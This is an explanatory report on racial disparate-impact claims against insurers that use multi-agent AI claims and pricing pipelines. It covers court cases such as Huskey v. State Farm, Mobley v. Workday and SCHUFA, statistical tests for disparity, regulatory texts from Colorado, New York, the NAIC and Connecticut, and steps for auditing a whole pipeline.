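If the respondents were a random sample, the true size of the first gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percentage points. The complaint's two categories for the number of contacts, "one-to-three" and "three or more", overlap and yet add up to 100%. State Farm (2023) called the survey's dividing lines arbitrary and objected that nothing showed the survey had controlled for anything except race. Customers with larger or more complicated losses, for example, would wait longer whatever their race. The company also argued that the plaintiffs had not identified a specific policy or explained how unnamed algorithms were biased.

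Judge Virginia Kendall allowed part of the case to continue in September 2023. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2023) accepts State Farm's decision to automate claims processing with algorithmic tools as a specific policy, and holds that the plaintiffs did not have to define it more precisely at that stage. They had to make the disparity and its cause plausible, and the survey, the allegations about Wynn's neighbour and the known tendency of fraud algorithms towards bias were enough. Kendall did not decide whether State Farm had discriminated, and the plaintiffs would have to prove causation at trial.

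The ruling also shows that housing law covers insurance only narrowly. Kendall dismissed a claim that State Farm had made the plaintiffs' homes unavailable, and another that depended on treating insurance as financial assistance. The surviving claim is under a section that forbids discrimination in services connected with the sale or rental of a home. In 1992, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin had applied that section to insurers' decisions to refuse home insurance and how to price it, and Kendall extended it to claims handling. She reasoned partly that lenders require borrowers to insure their homes. That reasoning wouldn't apply as easily to the tenant with the ruined furniture, and the section clearly doesn't cover ordinary car or life insurance.

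State Farm also invoked the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which protects state insurance law from conflicting federal law. Kendall found no conflict, since Illinois also forbids racial discrimination and requires insurers to settle claims promptly and fairly. But *Claims-handling Discrimination May Trigger FHA Liability* (Sampen, 2023) notes that State Farm could raise the defence again if the case depends on actuarial practices that state policy governs. The defence might therefore be stronger against a challenge to a pricing agent than against one to a claims agent. In a 1999 disability case, the same appeals court held that federal judges would interfere with state regulation if they decided whether limits on coverage were actuarially sound.

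The plaintiffs have since struggled to find the software. In a February 2024 order, which appears in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani observed that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any of the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools first and postponed the exchange of class-wide claims data to a second phase.

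That order of work saves money, but it suits a case about one faulty tool better than a case about composition. If the disparity comes from the way several tools fit together, the claims data would reveal it, but the plaintiffs get those data last. The plaintiffs also subpoenaed seven outside firms, including Salesforce and Duck Creek, but another judge temporarily paused the subpoenas in April 2024. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused to compel the disclosures the plaintiffs wanted. In February 2026, more than three years after the case began, the two sides were still exchanging evidence and the court had not certified a class. Other judges can treat Kendall's opinion as persuasive authority, but it doesn't bind them.

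### When the vendor answers too

Insurance regulators hold the insurer responsible for a vendor's component. Two other American cases ask whether a claimant can also sue the vendor.

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score that predicts how well an applicant will perform as a tenant. In a Massachusetts case filed in 2022, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers alleged that the score relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers, which pay much of the rent. SafeRent answered that landlords made the decisions, but in July 2023 a federal judge allowed the main housing claims against it to proceed. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders unless an independent body had validated the score. The court approved the settlement in November 2024 without a final ruling on whether the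 score was discriminatory.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that a software company's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), he argues that Workday was an "agent" in the legal sense (a party that acts on another's behalf), not his employer. In July 2024 the federal court in northern California found this plausible, because employers had allegedly handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that the ruling depended heavily on how much the software automated and decided.

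On that reasoning, a vendor whose triage agent determines which claims are investigated would be more exposed than one whose agent only summarises documents. The case also suggests how to define the practice being challenged. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to proceed together, treating Workday's recommendation system as a common policy even though many employers used it. This matters because the age claim falls under the stricter *Wards Cove* rule.

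Workday has kept contesting that claim. HR Dive reports that the company argued in January 2026 that the federal age statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two appeals courts had held. The trial judge disagreed and, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Wiessner, 2026) reports that claims under California law will also proceed. Neither this case nor *SafeRent* has established that a vendor discriminated, and both offer insurance lawyers only an analogy.

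### An upstream score as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach to the division of labour in its *SCHUFA* ruling of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

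The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's legal protection, because the agency could call its score mere preparation and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

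If a European insurer buys a fraud score from a vendor and its claims handlers refuse almost every claim that scores above a threshold, the vendor could be making the decision under Article 22, even though a person signs the refusal. That argument is weaker if the handlers regularly investigate and overrule the score. The ruling is harder to apply to a summary, which doesn't assign the customer a probability. It also adds little when one insurer runs every agent and no person intervenes, because the insurer is then clearly making an automated decision itself.

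*SCHUFA* interprets a regulation that covers insurers as well as lenders, so national courts in the EU must follow it in insurance cases too. But the ruling concerns data protection, so showing that a score was a "decision" does not show that it discriminated. Article 22 permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The customer usually then has a right to human intervention and to contest the result, and can use these rights without proving any disparity between groups.

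### The federal retreat from disparate impact

American federal agencies have largely stopped supporting disparate impact claims. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directs them to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that HUD said that September it would prioritise claims of intentional discrimination. In December, the Justice Department rescinded the disparate impact provisions in its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) report similar steps in June and July.

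HUD's disparate impact rule matters most for home insurance. HUD (2026) proposed in January to rescind the rule, including its three-stage order of proof. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026), the proposal would leave it entirely to courts to develop the standards. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

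These changes do not repeal any statute. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) notes that court precedent still recognises disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so private plaintiffs such as Huskey and Wynn can continue. Private employment claims also survive, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The changes to the funding rules are more final. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private people could not sue to enforce the disparate impact provisions in those rules, so nobody enforces them if the agencies don't.

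Courts could still narrow the housing claims. The 1992 appeals ruling on home insurance gave great weight to a HUD regulation, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The Court also said that earlier rulings based on such deference remain precedent, so State Farm would need more than the 2024 ruling to get the 1992 decision overturned.

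Plaintiffs can also still bring claims under state law. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September promising to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections. The guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. It does not list insurance, but state housing law may cover home insurance.

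Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) summarises HUD's view that courts, not agencies, should determine whether a practice has an unjustified discriminatory effect. The administration's executive order states that equal treatment guarantees equal opportunity, not equal outcomes. Critics of disparate impact also argue that businesses afraid of liability will use racial quotas to make their figures match. In *Inclusive Communities*, Kennedy gave that danger as a reason for requiring proof of causation.

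Supporters of disparate-impact claims, including Lehman (2026) in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, regard them as an important tool against housing discrimination. Kennedy agreed that they can expose unconscious prejudice and disguised hostility that are hard to prove directly. The argument is stronger for a pipeline assembled from several vendors' agents, because there may be no hostile motive to find. A rule requiring intent would then leave customers without a federal discrimination claim, however large the disparity.

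The worry about quotas is stronger when nobody can find the cause of a gap between groups, because the quickest way to close the gap is then to set different thresholds for different groups, which is disparate treatment. If a claimant can trace the gap to an intake agent that can't read handwritten receipts, the insurer can fix the agent for everyone without considering anyone's race.

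## Tests for disparate impact and what insurance regulators require

A statistical test for disparate impact starts with a list of cases, the outcome of each, and the group each customer belongs to. The analyst compares the groups' outcomes, checks whether permitted reasons explain any gap, looks for the data or step that causes it, and looks for a way to do the same job with a smaller gap. A choice at any of these stages can hide a gap or create one. The figures in the examples are invented.

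### Rates, ratios and the choice of outcome

Suppose an insurer pays 98% of group A's claims and 96% of group B's immediately, and refers the rest to fraud review. Group B's claims are twice as likely to go to review (4% versus 2%), but the adverse impact ratio for immediate payment is 0.96 / 0.98, or about 0.98, close to the 1 that would indicate equal payment rates.

The four-fifths rule is almost useless when most outcomes are favourable. B's rate of immediate payment would have to fall below 78.4% before its ratio to A's dropped under 0.80. By then the insurer would be referring B's claims almost eleven times as often as A's. Ratios of rare outcomes can instead overstate a disparity, since a rise from one referral in 10,000 claims to two doubles the rate.

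The size of the difference in percentage points doesn't depend on which outcome the analyst counts, and the odds ratio only inverts. The difference here is two points either way. The odds of immediate payment are 49 to 1 for group A (98 / 2) and 24 to 1 for group B (96 / 4), so the odds ratio of B to A is 0.49. For referral, the ratio is the reciprocal, 49 / 24, or 2.04. Reporting both groups' rates along with any ratio is safest.

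The analyst also has to rule out chance. If the insurer handled 1,000 claims from each group, it referred 20 of A's and 40 of B's. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about once in 100 samples. With 200 claims from each group, the counts would be 4 and 8, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in four. For an insurer with millions of claims, nearly every gap will be statistically significant, including gaps too small to matter.

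### Regression with permitted controls

Some gaps in approval rates have an explanation that the law accepts. Suppose 10% of group A and 30% of group B smoke, and a life insurer approves 95% of non-smokers and 70% of smokers in each group. It approves 92.5% of A's applications and 87.5% of B's. The five-point gap disappears when the analyst compares smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers.

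Regression makes this kind of comparison for many characteristics at once. For a yes/no outcome, the usual model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × G + c₁ × X₁ + c₂ × X₂ + …,

where p is the chance of approval, G is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A, and the Xs are the controls, such as age and smoking. The coefficient b describes the gap that remains between people who are alike on every control. Raising e to the power b gives the odds ratio. In the smoking example, b is zero once smoking is among the controls.

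The result of a disparate impact test depends largely on which variables the analyst controls for. If the analyst leaves out smoking, the test counts a difference in mortality risk as discrimination by the insurer. Controlling for a proxy for race can hide the disparity that the test was meant to find.

### Controls produced inside the pipeline

Pipelines make this second mistake easy. Suppose groups A and B each file 1,000 claims, 200 complex and 800 simple. An intake agent correctly marks every complex claim as complex. It also marks 200 of B's simple claims as complex, because it reads handwritten invoices poorly. The payment agent pays 90% of unmarked claims and 40% of marked claims within a week, regardless of group.

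| Claims compared | Group A paid within a week | Group B paid within a week | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Marked complex by the agent | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Not marked | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Complex on independent review | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Simple on independent review | 90% | 77.5% | 12.5 points |

A regression that controls for whether an earlier agent marked a claim as complex will find no disparity, because it compares group B's wrongly marked claims with group A's claims that really are complex. This is a fair test of the payment agent, but it hides the pipeline's entire disparity. Employment lawyers call such a control a tainted variable. The fraud score, the triage route and the damage model's estimate could all be tainted in the same way.

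It is safer to control for facts that were fixed before the pipeline started, such as the policy limit and the date of the loss, or that someone established independently of it. Limiting a test to such controls can be hard in practice. In the Financial Conduct Authority's study of British car insurance, for example, the main control was each insurer's own estimate of claims costs.

### Variables that predict the group

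If a gap remains after reasonable controls, the analyst can look for the information responsible. One test measures how well a variable predicts group membership, commonly using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen member of group B has a higher value than a randomly chosen member of group A, with ties counted as half. A variable with no predictive value scores 0.5, and one that predicts membership perfectly scores 1. If 60% of group B and 20% of group A have a certain flag, its AUC is 0.70.

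The analyst also adds group membership to the model of costs, because a variable can predict the group without being a proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense. In the two-territory pricing example, this cuts the effect of territory from $220 to $100. If the effect had stayed at $220, territory would have predicted costs entirely independently of group membership.

Neither test is reliable when applied to one variable at a time, as the two matching flags showed. An alternative is to divide the final gap among the variables with Shapley values, which average the change each variable makes across every possible order of adding them to the model. In the two-flag example, whichever flag is added first produces no gap, and the other produces all 60 points. Each flag comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 30 points. This is a reasonable way to divide the gap, but it could lead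 an insurer to repair both agents when changing the rule that compares the flags would be enough.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Even a justified practice may have a less harmful alternative. To search for one, an insurer decides how well the system must perform, builds several versions (three versions of a fraud check, for example), and compares how well each performs and how much its outcomes differ between groups.

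| Version | Fraudulent claims caught | A's valid claims delayed | B's valid claims delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 4% | 8% |
| Without purchased address history | 79% | 4% | 5% |
| Policy and claim data only | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Dropping the address history removes three of the four points of the gap and lowers detection by one point, so the current version would be hard to defend against that alternative. Using only policy and claim data closes the gap, but the insurer would miss twice as many fraudulent claims as it does now, so it could plausibly refuse that option.

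If an insurer retrains a model 100 times and keeps the version with the smallest gap, that small gap will be partly due to luck. The insurer should measure the gap again on claims that weren't used to choose the version. Searching for changes to only one agent can also miss better changes elsewhere in the pipeline, such as training the intake agent to read handwriting.

### Guessing race from names and addresses

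All of these tests require data on who belongs to which group, and most American insurers outside health don't have it. The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), a method that Ioan Voicu, an economist at a federal bank regulator, published in 2018. It starts with census data on the racial make-up of people who share a surname, then adjusts for the person's first name and neighbourhood.

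If 30% of people with a customer's surname belong to group B and the rest belong to group A, the odds that she belongs to B are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Her first name is twice as common in group B as in group A, which raises the odds to 0.86. Members of B are four times as likely as members of A to live in her neighbourhood, which raises the odds to 3.43, a probability of 77%. The calculation assumes that surname, first name and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. An analyst can then label her as B or count her as 77% of a member of B.

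Many Black and white Americans share the same surnames, so the method relies heavily on neighbourhood to classify them. As a result, it tends to misclassify Black people in mostly white areas and white people in mostly Black ones. People who took a spouse's surname and people of mixed ancestry are also difficult to classify.

If errors in labelling people's groups are unrelated to outcomes, they make gaps look smaller. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, the insurer approves 90% of A and 80% of B, and the method labels 80% of each group correctly. The people labelled A are then 80% A and 20% B, and their approval rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88%. The rate for those labelled B is 82%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. An analyst who knows the error rate can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 0.6, which is twice the accuracy minus one.

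Mislabelling shrinks the measured gap more when the group is small. If B makes up only 10% of customers and everything else stays the same, fewer than a third of the people labelled B belong to it, and the 10-point gap is measured as 2.8 points.

This reasoning fails if the pipeline itself uses addresses, because BIFSG's mistakes and the pipeline's outcomes then both depend on where people live. As an extreme example, suppose 80% of group A lives in the North, 80% of group B lives in the South, and the analyst labels everyone in the North as A and everyone in the South as B. The labels are still correct for 80% of each group.

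| How the pipeline decides | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes unrelated to district: approves 90% of A and 80% of B | 10 points | 6 points |
| Approves 90% in the North and 80% in the South, whatever the group | 6 points | 10 points |
| Approves 90% of everyone except B's members in the North, of whom it approves 40% | 10 points | 10 points in B's favour |

When outcomes depend only on district, the labels exaggerate the gap because they match the insurer's decisions better than the actual groups. In the last row, the labels reverse the gap because the pipeline treats members of B who live among A worst, and the analyst has counted all of them as A. A fraud check that reacts to names that are unusual for a neighbourhood could produce this result.

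Real errors should be milder, since BIFSG also uses names. But the 0.6 correction would make the second row worse and leave the sign wrong in the third. Counting people by probability instead of by label doesn't solve the problem either. An analyst would need to know some customers' true group to check whether the mistakes are related to outcomes. The study of car premiums in Washington, which inferred race from names and addresses, was partly protected from this problem because insurers there are not allowed to price by territory. Other factors that vary by neighbourhood could still have distorted its results.

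### What each regulator examines

American regulators differ in whether they examine single variables, models or the final outcomes for customers. The five texts compared here are Colorado's governance regulation, its draft testing rule, New York's circular letter, an NAIC questionnaire and a new Connecticut proposal.

| Text | What it examines | Numerical threshold | Third-party components | AI agents |
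|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | Governance of data and models, including tests for unfair discrimination | None | Covered; insurer remains responsible | Not mentioned |
| Colorado draft testing rule (2023) | Final approval and price, then the data and models behind a gap | 5 points or 5% | Covers external data and models that use it | Not mentioned |
| New York Circular Letter No. 7 (2024) | Effects on underwriting and pricing, then explanations and alternatives | None | Covered; insurer remains responsible | Not mentioned |
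| NAIC questionnaire, version 5.0 (2026) | Mostly single models | None | Covered | Defined |
| Connecticut proposal (2026) | AI in underwriting and claims | None reported | Not reported | Would require a way to halt unauthorised actions |

### Colorado's thresholds

Colorado issued Regulation 10-1-1 under its 2021 statute. The regulation took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and the state extended it to private car and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of their external data, algorithms and predictive models, and must document how they test for unfair discrimination, what they found and what they did about it. They can choose which statistic to use. The regulation doesn't cover home or renters' insurance, so it doesn't apply to the burst-pipe claim.

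The draft testing rule of September 2023 was far more specific, though it applied only to life insurance and was still a draft in 2025. Under it, insurers would estimate applicants' race and ethnicity with BIFSG, then use regression to compare Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with white ones. The regression would control for factors such as age, tobacco use and the type and size of the policy. If a group's approval rate differed from that of white applicants by at least five percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant, the insurer would have to investigate which data and models contributed to it. A similar test, with a threshold of 5%, would apply to the price per $1,000 of cover.

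This is close to an end-to-end test because it starts with the decision the applicant receives, so an insurer could not pass it by showing that each agent is fair. However, it has three weaknesses for pipelines. First, approval rates of 98% and 96% would pass, although one group is refused twice as often as the other. Second, errors in BIFSG could hide a gap above the threshold. With groups of equal size and 80% accuracy, a true gap of eight points would appear as 4.8. Third, the type and size of the policy may not be fixed in advance. If a marketing agent steers one group towards policies with lower approval rates, controlling for policy type would remove the effect of that steering from the result.

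### New York's three steps

New York's letter applies to underwriting and pricing with external data or AI, and describes a minimum assessment in three steps:

1. The insurer checks whether the data or system has a disproportionate adverse effect on similar customers or on a protected class. If there is no sign of one, it can stop.
2. If there is, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Without one, it should change its use of the data or system and assess the new version.
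3. If it has an explanation, it should still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that reasonably meets its business needs, and document the search.

The sequence of steps resembles burden-shifting in a court case, except that the insurer performs every step itself, before anyone complains. The letter encourages insurers to use several statistics, including the adverse impact ratio, the odds ratio for denials, and measures of which variables drive a disparity.

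The letter sets no cut-off for the first step, so the choice of statistic can decide whether the insurer continues to the later steps. If approval rates for two groups are 98% and 96%, there appears to be no disparity to explain under the adverse impact ratio, but under the odds ratio one group appears to be denied about twice as often as the other. The letter refers to several statistics, which should make it harder for insurers to report only the convenient one. It does not specify whether insurers should assess each agent or the whole pipeline. Its focus on effects on customers favours assessing the whole pipeline, but its terms would also let an insurer assess one system at a time.

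### The NAIC questionnaire

The NAIC cannot make law for the states, but it has drafted a questionnaire that state examiners can use when they review an insurer. Originally called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, it is titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* in the September 2026 draft, version 5.0. Its four exhibits cover the number of AI systems and models an insurer has (A), governance (B), individual high-risk models (C), and the data they use, from aerial images to voice analysis (D).

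Exhibit C, which contains the main question about discrimination, asks the insurer how it tests a model's outputs and when it last did so. It lists accuracy, drift (the decay of a model's performance over time) and unfair discrimination as examples of what to test for. The draft specifies no statistic, comparison group or threshold, and the insurer sets its own criteria for high-risk models. An insurer could therefore answer fully by describing how it tests each agent separately.

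The draft defines a model as a component of an AI system, but it lets a company discuss with the regulator whether to answer for the whole system instead of the individual model. Examiners can also request an inventory that describes the broader use of each model, which would help them see which agents work together. However, the questionnaire does not instruct the insurer to compare the pipeline's final outcomes across groups.

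The draft explicitly covers agentic AI, which it defines as systems that pursue objectives over several steps without needing human input at each one. Exhibit A counts generative and agentic models in one column. A summarising agent might still be left out of the count of models with a "direct consumer impact", which covers systems that automate or suggest a decision. The draft classes a system that gives a person information without suggesting a decision as "support". The agent that dropped the tenant's explanation in the burst-pipe claim could fall into that category.

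Margin notes in NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) show that staff had earlier removed the word "indirectly" from the questions about the uses of AI, subject to the working group's confirmation. The question on consumers then covered systems that generate a material impact "directly". A narrow reading of that word would leave out the many agents in a pipeline that affect the customer only through the next agent.

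Other changes make the questionnaire more demanding. The early 2026 draft asked how a company handles the "residual" risk of unfair trade practices, the risk left after its controls. Version 5.0 asks about inherent risk, before any controls. The new version adds questions about how insurers oversee third-party models and make models explainable, according to the staff's summary of changes, NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. Exhibit C asks whether the insurer can modify a model it bought, which matters if a test finds a problem.

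### The twelve-state pilot

The first plan for NAIC's pilot of its AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a questionnaire, included ten states, and Louisiana and California joined later. Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues give the pilot's dates as March to September 2026 in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. Minutes of the NAIC working group's August meeting record that the states conferred almost weekly. Some states used the questionnaire in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out separately. Each state could change the questions, so the answers may not be comparable.

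The pilot's scope widened in September, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. Version 5.0 explicitly treats generalised linear models as a form of machine learning that can cause unfair discrimination. This matters for pipelines because an agent may pass its output to a conventional pricing formula. The draft also lets examiners stop after Exhibit A if an insurer's use of AI seems limited or low in risk.

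The NAIC's timetable allowed 30 days for comments on version 5.0 and 14 days for comments on version 6.0 in October, with version 7.0 to be considered for adoption at the national meeting in November. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported on 16 November that California's insurance department was asking insurers how they use AI and inviting public comments.

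### Connecticut's proposal

Connecticut took part in the pilot, and its version of the NAIC's model bulletin adds an annual certification for insurers, according to Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024). On 4 December 2026, Rodriguez's *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (2026) reported a proposal that would also require insurers to keep testing their AI and to have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions.

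Ongoing testing would suit agents, whose behaviour can change when a vendor updates a model or an insurer rewrites a prompt. Including claims would also fill a gap in New York's letter and Colorado's draft rule. The reported terms don't specify whether insurers would test each component or the final outcome, or whether they would have to compare racial groups.

Imsirovic, the AM Best analyst, told NAIC's working group that a company using agents should be able to show tested permissions, a log of actions, a kill switch and a person with authority to override. These controls would help if an agent paid a claim it had no authority to pay. They would not prevent the intake agent from misreading handwriting, because every action in that pipeline is authorised, but an analyst could use the log to find the wrongly marked claims.

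### Objections from insurers and consumer advocates

Insurers feared that examiners' questions would be treated as rules. If an examiner asks whether the board approved an AI programme, a company without that approval may conclude that it has broken a requirement that no legislature adopted. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) suggested wording to prevent this, according to margin notes in the early 2026 draft. Version 5.0 states that its governance questions are not intended to create new requirements.

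At a meeting of regulators in 2025, David Snyder of the trade group APCIA asked whether the pilot of the NAIC's AI evaluation tool would be mandatory. Commissioner Michael Humphreys of Pennsylvania replied, according to NAIC materials, that the organisation had no authority to bind states to it and that each state would decide. In InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, similarly described the tool as one more option for examiners, which they need not use. Those answers cover whether regulators must use the tool, not whether insurers may refuse a request. The law firm Foley, in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, advises companies that receive a request to treat it like an early-stage examination inquiry.

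Another complaint was that Exhibit D was burdensome. One comment letter collected by NAIC suggested that NAIC's privacy working group might be a better place for questions about types of data. The drafters kept the exhibit, including its row for age, gender, ethnicity and race, but removed a repetitive column and told regulators they could adapt the list to the kind of insurance. That seems a fair compromise, because a regulator who doesn't know that one agent uses location and another uses household composition has little chance of spotting what can be inferred from the two together.

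Snyder said at the same meeting that the industry was united in seeing no need for a model law on AI and preferred to work with the NAIC on further guidance. Humphreys had already said that regulators had not decided where to take their discussions of a model law. According to Hilton (2025), in *Switching Sides*, consumer advocates thought the NAIC's effort was "devoid of any guidance" and reflected too close a relationship with the industry.

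The advocates have the stronger case on testing. The drafters answered many of the industry's objections by narrowing or clarifying questions, but version 5.0 still doesn't define a satisfactory test for discrimination. A single national threshold might be a mistake because a measured gap depends so much on the outcome, the controls and the errors in BIFSG. Regulators could still require insurers to report both groups' rates, name their controls and state how they identified race. The states will keep the answers confidential to the extent their laws allow, so outsiders may learn little about how insurers test unless regulators publish combined results.

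## How to audit a whole pipeline

None of the regulators' texts explains how to test several agents together. Researchers have developed and tried most of the necessary methods, but mostly outside insurance. An insurer can start with the methods that use its existing records and do reruns only where it needs them. The insurance figures below are invented.

| Step | Failure it catches | Support so far |
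|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the outcome | Harm outside the final decision, such as delay or abandonment | Actuarial guidance |
| 2. Record every handoff, version and route | Gaps that nobody can trace; customers who vanish from the data | Proposal |
| 3. Compare final outcomes by group | Small disadvantages that add up | Used on real prices and decisions |
| 4. Test each gate on the people who reach it | Component tests on the wrong population | Used in child protection |
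| 5. Predict group from all the handoffs together | Proxies that exist only in combination | Tested on single models |
| 6. Run matched cases repeatedly | Reactions to a name, a turn of phrase or a place | Tested in a simulated pipeline |
| 7. Replace one agent's output and replay | Wrong guesses about the cause | Tested in simulated networks |
| 8. Repeat after any change | Results that no longer apply | Proposal |

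### Outcomes and records

An insurer that counts only payments and refusals will miss much of what happens to claimants. *A Practical Guide to Navigating Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Leong, Moncher and Jordan, 2024) suggests that insurers also consider how long customers wait for a settlement. In a claims pipeline, it also matters whether a claim is referred for investigation and whether the claimant abandons it.

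An audit should start from everyone who filed a claim, because counting only decided claims can miss a disparity in who gives up. Suppose groups A and B each file 1,000 valid claims. An agent asks 100 of A's claimants and 400 of B's for more documents, and half of those it asks give up. The insurer then pays 90% of the remaining claims from each group. The payment rates are equal among decided claims, but the insurer has paid 85.5% of all the claims A filed and only 72% of B's. The audit should also measure the share paid within a fixed period, such as 30 days, so that it includes claims that are still open.

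The records have to allow someone to reconstruct a decision months later. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and regulation on hiring systems that employers assemble from several vendors' parts. It proposes logging the system's version, settings, thresholds and any manual override for each decision, along with the dates of vendors' updates.

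To replay a decision, the insurer must keep the exact text or score that each agent received and passed on, the prompt, the route, the time of each step and any outside data as it stood then. If a weather agent looked up a storm in March, a replay in September should use the March record. The insurer also needs the old model. Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that vendors may not keep past versions, so the contract should require them to.

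The log should also distinguish values the customer supplied from values an agent filled in. In an example from Leong and colleagues, annual mileage is missing more often for Black customers. An insurer that cautiously fills the blanks with a high figure makes those customers look riskier than they are, and a later agent that sees only the completed record cannot tell which figures were filled in.

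Even complete logs may not show whether each agent did its job. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes an eight-agent system that helps people write prompts. The system's logs provided evidence about the work of only three agents. An insurer needs an independent standard for checking any agent whose work can't be judged from the logs. For an intake agent, staff could reread a random sample of invoices and photographs and compare their own records with the agent's.

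### Final outcomes and separate gates

The end-to-end test compares the chosen outcome across groups for everyone who entered the pipeline. The auditor then repeats the comparison at each gate, using only the cases that reached that gate.

Both tests are harder if the auditor wants to compare people who deserved the same outcome, because an insurer seldom learns what would have happened to the people it turned away. In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) solved a similar problem using more than 200,000 reports of child maltreatment in Michigan. Hotline screeners choose which reports to investigate, and investigators choose which children to place in foster care. The researchers wanted to compare Black and white children at equal risk of further maltreatment at home, but nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child in foster care.

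Their solution relied on cases being assigned to staff nearly at random. Some screeners and investigators handle cases that almost never end in foster care. The children in those cases are roughly a random sample, so what later happens to them at home indicates the risk in each racial group as a whole.

An insurer could adapt this to underwriting if it assigned applications at random to underwriters who differ in strictness. The losses on customers whom the most lenient underwriters accepted would help it estimate the losses on people whom stricter ones declined. If software makes every decision, the insurer could accept a small random share of the applications it would normally decline. It would lose money on some of them, but it would learn whether its refusals were right.

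Whether the insurer paid a claim doesn't show whether the claim was valid. To check validity, the insurer could give a random sample of refused and abandoned claims to investigators who don't know what the pipeline decided.

### Why small gaps escape component tests

A component test can miss a small gap simply because it covers too few people. Suppose the true pass rates for two groups are p and q. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of people an auditor needs in each group is about

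n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

The earlier figures of 1,700 and 6,500 claims per group come from this formula. Halving the gap to be detected, from four points to two, roughly quadruples the required sample.

Now suppose three gates in a row each pass 80% of group A and 78% of group B, and each group files 3,000 claims.

| Test | Claims tested (A / B) | Pass rates (A / B) | Chance of detecting the gap |
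|---|---|---|---|
| First gate | 3,000 / 3,000 | 80% / 78% | 48% |
| Second gate | 2,400 / 2,340 | 80% / 78% | 39% |
| Third gate | 1,920 / 1,825 | 80% / 78% | 32% |
| Whole pipeline | 3,000 / 3,000 | 51.2% / 47.5% | 83% |

If a different vendor tests each gate, each test will probably find nothing, although the end-to-end test will probably find the gap. An auditor who sees all three gate results will find at least one significant about 79% of the time. But three tests at the 5% level would also raise a false alarm in about 14% of perfectly fair pipelines.

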